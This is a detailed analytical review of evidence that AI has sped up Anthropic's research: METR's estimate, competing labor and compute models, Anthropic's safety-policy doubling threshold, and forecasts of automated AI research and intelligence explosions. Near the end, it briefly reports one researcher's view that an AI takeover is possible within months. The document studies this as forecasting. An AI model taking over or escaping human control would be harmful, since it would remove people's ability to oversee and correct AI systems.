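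The second step calculates the labor speedup needed to make algorithmic progress 2x to 3x as fast. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labor and experiment compute equal weight. If experiment compute stays on its usual path, the speedup in algorithmic progress is the square root of the labor speedup, so labor must speed up by 4x to 9x. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labor gives a slightly lower range, from 3.5x to 7.4x.

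The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes progress twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, so it needs more and more labor to keep up that pace. AI had already been speeding up progress for several months, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x and calls it very uncertain.

The third step could add much more than that. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which implies that the effort needed for each further percentage gain in efficiency rises in proportion to the efficiency already reached. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as usual for three months, efficiency ends up about 1.5 times as high as it would have been, so keeping up the pace takes 2.5 × 1.5, or about 3.8, times the usual research effort. With Cotra's equal weights and no extra compute,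 that requires 14 times the labor. After a full year at that pace, it would require about 170 times. Nobody at Anthropic reports a labor increase anywhere near that large, so labor alone probably can't explain a full year of doubled progress. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than this estimate implies, or something else contributed.

Cotra notes that 10x lines up surprisingly well with the 12x from the Slack polls. This agreement supports the 10x figure only weakly, because METR's other evidence gives good reason to think that people overstate how much AI speeds them up. The 10x figure also depends on METR's estimate that overall progress is 2 times as fast. If it were only 1.4 times as fast, as in the estimate with all developers' models, Greenblatt's formula would imply that labor is only 2.4 times as fast.

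### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate. On November 28, Tadepalli argued that this is the wrong assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

The argument starts from a lab's incentive to buy more chips when its researchers become more productive. If AI makes labor K times as productive and chips cost the same however many the lab buys, a sensible lab ends up with K times as much experiment compute as it would otherwise have had. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by

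K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labor contributes the first factor and compute the second, so on a logarithmic scale, 55% of the credit goes to AI and 45% to the extra compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. METR attributed the other 20% to neither.

How much faster researchers have to work depends heavily on whether experiment compute rises along with their labor. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires labor to be 5.3 times as fast if compute stays on its usual path, but only 2.5 times as fast if compute rises by the same factor. The table shows both cases for different readings of METR's evidence, assuming that algorithms account for two thirds of progress and cause the whole acceleration.

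| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labor speedup, usual compute | Labor speedup, compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x | 2.0x | 1.45x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| 1.9x | 2.35x | 4.7x | 2.35x |
| 2x | 2.5x | 5.3x | 2.5x |
| 3x | 4x | 12x | 4x |

The last column makes METR's finding much easier to reconcile with the evidence on code. Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code volume was that AI had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive by the spring. Doubling progress would require a 5.3x productivity gain without extra compute, but exactly 2.5x if compute rose in step.

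The last column also doesn't depend on the exponents, as long as they add up to 1. This matters because Anthropic's spending on staff and chips suggested a labor exponent of about 0.2. With that exponent and no extra compute, researchers would have to be almost 100 times as fast to double overall progress. With extra compute, 2.5 times as fast would still be enough, but AI's share of the joint gain would fall from 55% to 20%.

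### When chips get more expensive

The weakest part of the argument, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that extra compute always costs the same. A lab gets more experiment compute by buying chips or by taking them from training and from customers, and both probably become more expensive as it adds more. The lab would then add less compute, so AI would account for more of the speedup. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of the next chip rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of experiment compute. The table shows AI's share for several rates of increase, still assuming that algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

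| Rise in chip cost per doubling of experiment compute | Labor speedup needed | Extra experiment compute | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5x | 2.5x | 55% |
| 1.5x | 3.3x | 1.8x | 72% |
| 2x | 3.6x | 1.6x | 78% |
| 2.5x | 3.8x | 1.5x | 81% |
| no extra chips at any price | 5.3x | none | 100% |

Tadepalli finds the fourth row implausible, but even a modest rise in cost moves the split far from 55–45. Anthropic said that it paid significantly more for short-term compute in the third quarter than for compute under long contracts, so chips were not available at a constant price.

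Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on how much compute it added. Its R&D compute cost about $4.1 billion in 2025 and perhaps $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate 6.5 times as high. Kwa estimates that compute usually triples each year, which would have increased it by a factor of 3.4 over that period. Anthropic's R&D compute was about 1.9 times the level expected from usual growth, or about 1.6 times if half of it cost 1.5 times the normal price. That would put the labor speedup between 3.1x and 3.6x and AI's share of the joint gain at about 70–80%. These numbers include final training runs and depend on an outside guess about normal growth. If Anthropic's compute was already growing faster than 3x a year, the extra compute was smaller and AI's share larger.

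If labor and compute are complements, AI's share is even lower. Tadepalli thinks the remark about being short of ideas and compute suggests that labor and compute are complements, and calculates that AI's share would then stay under 75% even if the cost of chips quadrupled with each doubling.

Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. AI would deserve 80% of the credit at constant prices only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli doubts this, because labs are so careful about how they divide their compute. But labs order most of their chips a year or two ahead, so some delay is plausible.

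METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effect of the extra experiment compute, since the compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive. Anthropic would lose both the productivity gain and the compute gain if it had no AI tools, but only the compute gain if it kept the tools and couldn't add chips. With labor 2.5 times as fast and no extra compute, algorithms would improve 1.66 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.44 times as fast, not twice as fast.

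This second case matters most to anyone who wants to slow AI progress by limiting chips. Tadepalli concludes that compute's large role strengthens the case for rules restricting R&D compute. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reads METR's report as finding no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. Tadepalli agrees that experiment compute won't be a bottleneck, but only because Anthropic can keep buying more of it.

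### Public discoveries

If AI speeds up research inside a lab, it should also speed up research that outsiders can see. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Cunningham and Rush plotted every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for changes in slope. Discoveries of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they found these harder to measure. Optimizations, the category closest to algorithmic progress in AI, showed no dramatic acceleration.

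The result for mathematics is out of date, because AI systems have since solved several famous open problems. The result for optimizations is harder to dismiss, but it covers only published work, and METR thinks it's quite plausible that labs are making discoveries they don't disclose. A lab that found a 1.2x compute multiplier would have little reason to publish it. The note is therefore weak evidence against acceleration at Anthropic, and it shows that outsiders can't easily detect such acceleration from public results.

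### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates the company's progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

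In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered an overall speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

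In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5x or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

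In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that METR's findings showed it had already done so. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the filing doesn't confirm that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by then. A few days earlier, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, had written that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

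The second condition raises Tadepalli's question again, because the policy excludes acceleration that comes from compute, and Anthropic bought some of its experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. If that compute counts as part of AI's contribution, a 2.5x labor speedup could be enough to double overall progress; otherwise, the speedup would have to be about 5.3x.

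## Forecasts of how much of a coding speedup carries through

Before METR published its estimate, several forecasters had estimated how much of a coding speedup carries through to AI progress, or had argued that little of it does. METR's estimate can now serve as a check on those forecasts.

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the research loop inside a leading lab. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tied that model to estimates of the coding speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecasts again on November 10, five days after METR's report.

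Others give compute a larger role. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast released on November 27, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expressed broader skepticism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

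| Forecaster | Date | Labor against compute | Speedup it starts from | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | no formula | none | no "fast takeoff"; transformative effects take decades |
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | labor exponent of 0 | any | no effect on progress |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | σ of about 0.87 | coding 1.8x | algorithmic progress 1.1x |
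| Greenblatt | April 2026 | labor exponent of 0.55 | engineering 1.6x | overall progress 1.15x–1.2x |
| Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's settings | August 2026 | same model | coding 2x | under 4% chance that AI speeds up overall progress 1.7x by November |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | same model | overall progress 1.7x, from METR | AI better than human researchers in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | fixed compute and data set the limit | none | 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years |
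| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | same model | overall progress 1.7x, from METR | over 50% chance before 2029 |

The predictions are in different units. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, the AI Futures Project's 1.1x comes to about 1.07x overall.

### Coding and judgment in the AI Futures Model

The model splits coding into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as it improves. The tasks substitute poorly for one another (σ of about 0.33), so the ones AI can't yet do limit total coding labor. The model then takes the square root of total coding labor to allow for duplicated work, so a 1.8x coding speedup counts as about 1.3x. Finally, it combines coding labor with experiment compute as mild complements (σ of about 0.87).

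Suppose AI speeds up coding 20x, which is Kokotajlo's guess for the point at which a lab would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to code. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, and if coding labor and compute have equal weights, a simplification for this example, the lab runs experiments only about twice as fast as before. The modelers' 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labor runs from 2x to about 200x.

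The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, so a lab with better judgment gets more from the same chips, and the ceiling on coding labor doesn't apply to taste. The original model gave a top researcher 3.7 times the taste of a median one. In the model, AI replaces the weakest researchers first, then surpasses the rest. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so each advance speeds up the next only if taste improves fast enough to outpace that difficulty. With Eli Lifland's settings, better taste alone was enough for that in 38% of the original simulations.

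Faster coding therefore matters less in this model than the name of its milestone, Automated Coder, suggests. Much depends on whether AI's judgment keeps improving and carries over to large experiments. Lifland slightly raised the assumed rate at which that judgment improves in August because of early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks that are easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn's later results point the same way, but their experiments also ran on a single chip.

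### Extrapolating the coding speedup

The August update also used a simpler forecast of when coding will be fully automated. It assumes that the coding speedup minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target speedup − 1) / (current speedup − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speedup of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The speedup minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the date at May 2028. The table shows how much the date depends on the two present-day estimates.

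| Coding speedup in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The 1.2x is the upper end of what METR's second trial with developers suggested, and the 4x comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. The speedup reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If staff overrate their tools, the surveys could still give a usable growth rate, but only if the overrating has stayed a constant factor.

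Lifland also expected coding to take longer to automate than the model forecast, partly because the model has no separate limit on data and partly because earlier versions' forecasts had been too fast.

### Greenblatt's discounts

Greenblatt thought AI was speeding up engineering by about 1.4x at the start of 2026, and that the speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached 1.6x by April. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt discounted this to a 1.15x–1.2x speedup in overall progress, because engineering is only part of research labor and labor is only part of what drives progress.

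In Greenblatt's formula, with algorithms at two thirds of progress and experiment compute fixed, an overall speedup of 1.15x to 1.2x requires research labor as a whole to be 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast. Almost none of the loss therefore comes from the part of research that isn't engineering. If engineering were only half of research labor, a 1.6x engineering speedup would give about 1.09x overall. But Greenblatt's "engineering" includes deciding what to build and meeting other engineers, so it should take up more of the week than the coding in Kwa's calculation.

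METR's numbers from the autumn are much higher. Lifland and colleagues read them as a 1.7x speedup of overall progress from AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Under Greenblatt's formula, that speedup requires labor to work 3.7 times as fast. The part that AI adds would have had to double about every three months since April, close to the pace in Anthropic's surveys.

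If Anthropic's experiment compute rose in step with its labor, as Tadepalli argues, labor would need to be only about 2.05 times as fast, and the speedup beyond 1x would have doubled roughly once in seven months. Greenblatt's April figure would then fit a fairly ordinary trend. Greenblatt also expected Anthropic to gain more than OpenAI, and OpenAI much more than Google DeepMind, so METR's finding probably applies to the top of the field.

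### A forecast with no role for labor

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Their model makes its growth proportional to

growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute

The second term is algorithmic progress. The 0.95 is the return to research after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, taken from Ho and Whitfill. Labor doesn't appear in this term, so faster coding has no effect on it. The paper calls this assumption contestable but adopts it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

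In the model, halving compute growth also halves time-horizon growth. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. That slowdown hasn't started, so the main forecast is still untested. The paper also found that time horizons rise steadily with training compute in open models, but this doesn't test its assumption about labor.

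A variant that includes human labor gives nearly the same result, with growth falling by 45% instead of 50%. It puts two thirds of the weight on labor, whereas Ho and Whitfill put two thirds on compute, but swapping the weights only moves the result between about 43% and 47%. Faster coding does have some effect in this variant. If AI doubled researchers' effectiveness every year, on top of 1.6x growth in staff, time horizons would grow 10% to 22% faster in the long run, depending on the weights.

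The strict version fits METR's findings poorly. Suppose training and experiment compute had both been growing 3.7x a year, Ho and Whitfill's figure for experiment compute at OpenAI. Experiment compute would have to grow about 50x a year to double the pace of overall progress with no faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's spending on R&D compute has recently grown a little over 5x a year, which in this model speeds up progress by at most about 1.14x. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x, so the gap could be modest, but if the speedup is 2x, something other than compute must be contributing.

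### Skepticism about the feedback loop

In the conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil said their main disagreement was over the software-only singularity, another name for the software intelligence explosion, in which both chips and non-synthetic data stay roughly fixed. Erdil called the evidence "not sufficient to give high credence to that". On Erdil's view, faster coding could bring real gains before the fixed chips and data limited further progress.

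Coding agents can ease part of the data limit, as when Cursor used them to generate training tasks, but only where a program can check the result. Kokotajlo replied that AI's need for so much data is a weakness that will disappear once automated researchers work on it. Nobody has tested this prediction, because no lab has automated its research.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and people adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. A coding speedup inside a lab mostly affects the first stage, so their forecast that large social effects will take decades could hold even if Anthropic doubled its pace. Their rejection of a fast takeoff is more vulnerable to evidence of a speedup, but they deliberately give no probabilities for their predictions, so there is no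 number to update in light of METR's evidence.

### Who revised in November

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. Kokotajlo's median forecast was then late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update changed it little.

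In August the group judged that events were unfolding at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. In November it interpreted METR's results as showing that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the forecast chance of that result had been less than 4%.

The November forecasts are for a later milestone than automated coding, when a lab would rather rely on an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this before 2029. All the authors now think it is likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

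| Method | Date for an AI better than human researchers |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match METR's 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speeds up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | late 2027 |
| Trend in staff estimates of the labor speedup | mid-2028 |

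The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the inputs come from Anthropic or from METR's study of Anthropic. The earliest date also depends on parameter values that the model's makers had thought very unlikely. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because runs that start with a higher speedup grow more slowly. Tadepalli's split credits AI labor with 44% of the acceleration, which would make the target 2^0.44, or about 1.36x, instead of 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

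Several others shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI better than human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected months earlier.

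*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, November 22, 2026) largely endorses METR's findings but argues that people were updating too quickly. Even if METR is right about Anthropic, it studied AI research, so its evidence doesn't show whether an automated researcher could soon master every other field, where data may be much harder to collect.

Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so they don't settle who is overreacting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow, with company leaders only slightly too fast. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's records of internal work. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from benchmarks gave tasks 33 times as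 long as OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027* gave tasks more than 110 times as long as either. A forecast can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still greatly overestimate progress on messy work, and most of a frontier lab's research is closer to messy work.

### Twenty percent against fifty

By the end of November, Patel put Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at over 50%. Both thought the difference was smaller than it sounds, and that either probability justifies a serious plan. Their expectations for the world beyond the labs differ more. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that a large acceleration will probably follow.

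Erdil described an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. On fixed chips, algorithms would have to supply all of that progress, so if they normally supply two thirds, they would have to improve 30 times as fast as usual. By Davidson's ceilings for Forethought, unlimited labor can't produce a 30x speedup if σ is 0.71, but just can if σ is 0.83. At the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.87, the ceiling is about 87x. No existing data can distinguish 0.71 from 0.83, so the data can't settle whether the explosion Erdil described is possible on fixed chips.

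The gains would also have to continue. If algorithms normally become 3x as efficient each year, ten years of overall progress with a fixed supply of chips would require making them about 14 million times as efficient. Today's speedup, even at 2x, comes from a lab that is still adding chips quickly, so it is little evidence of how far the loop would run without more chips.
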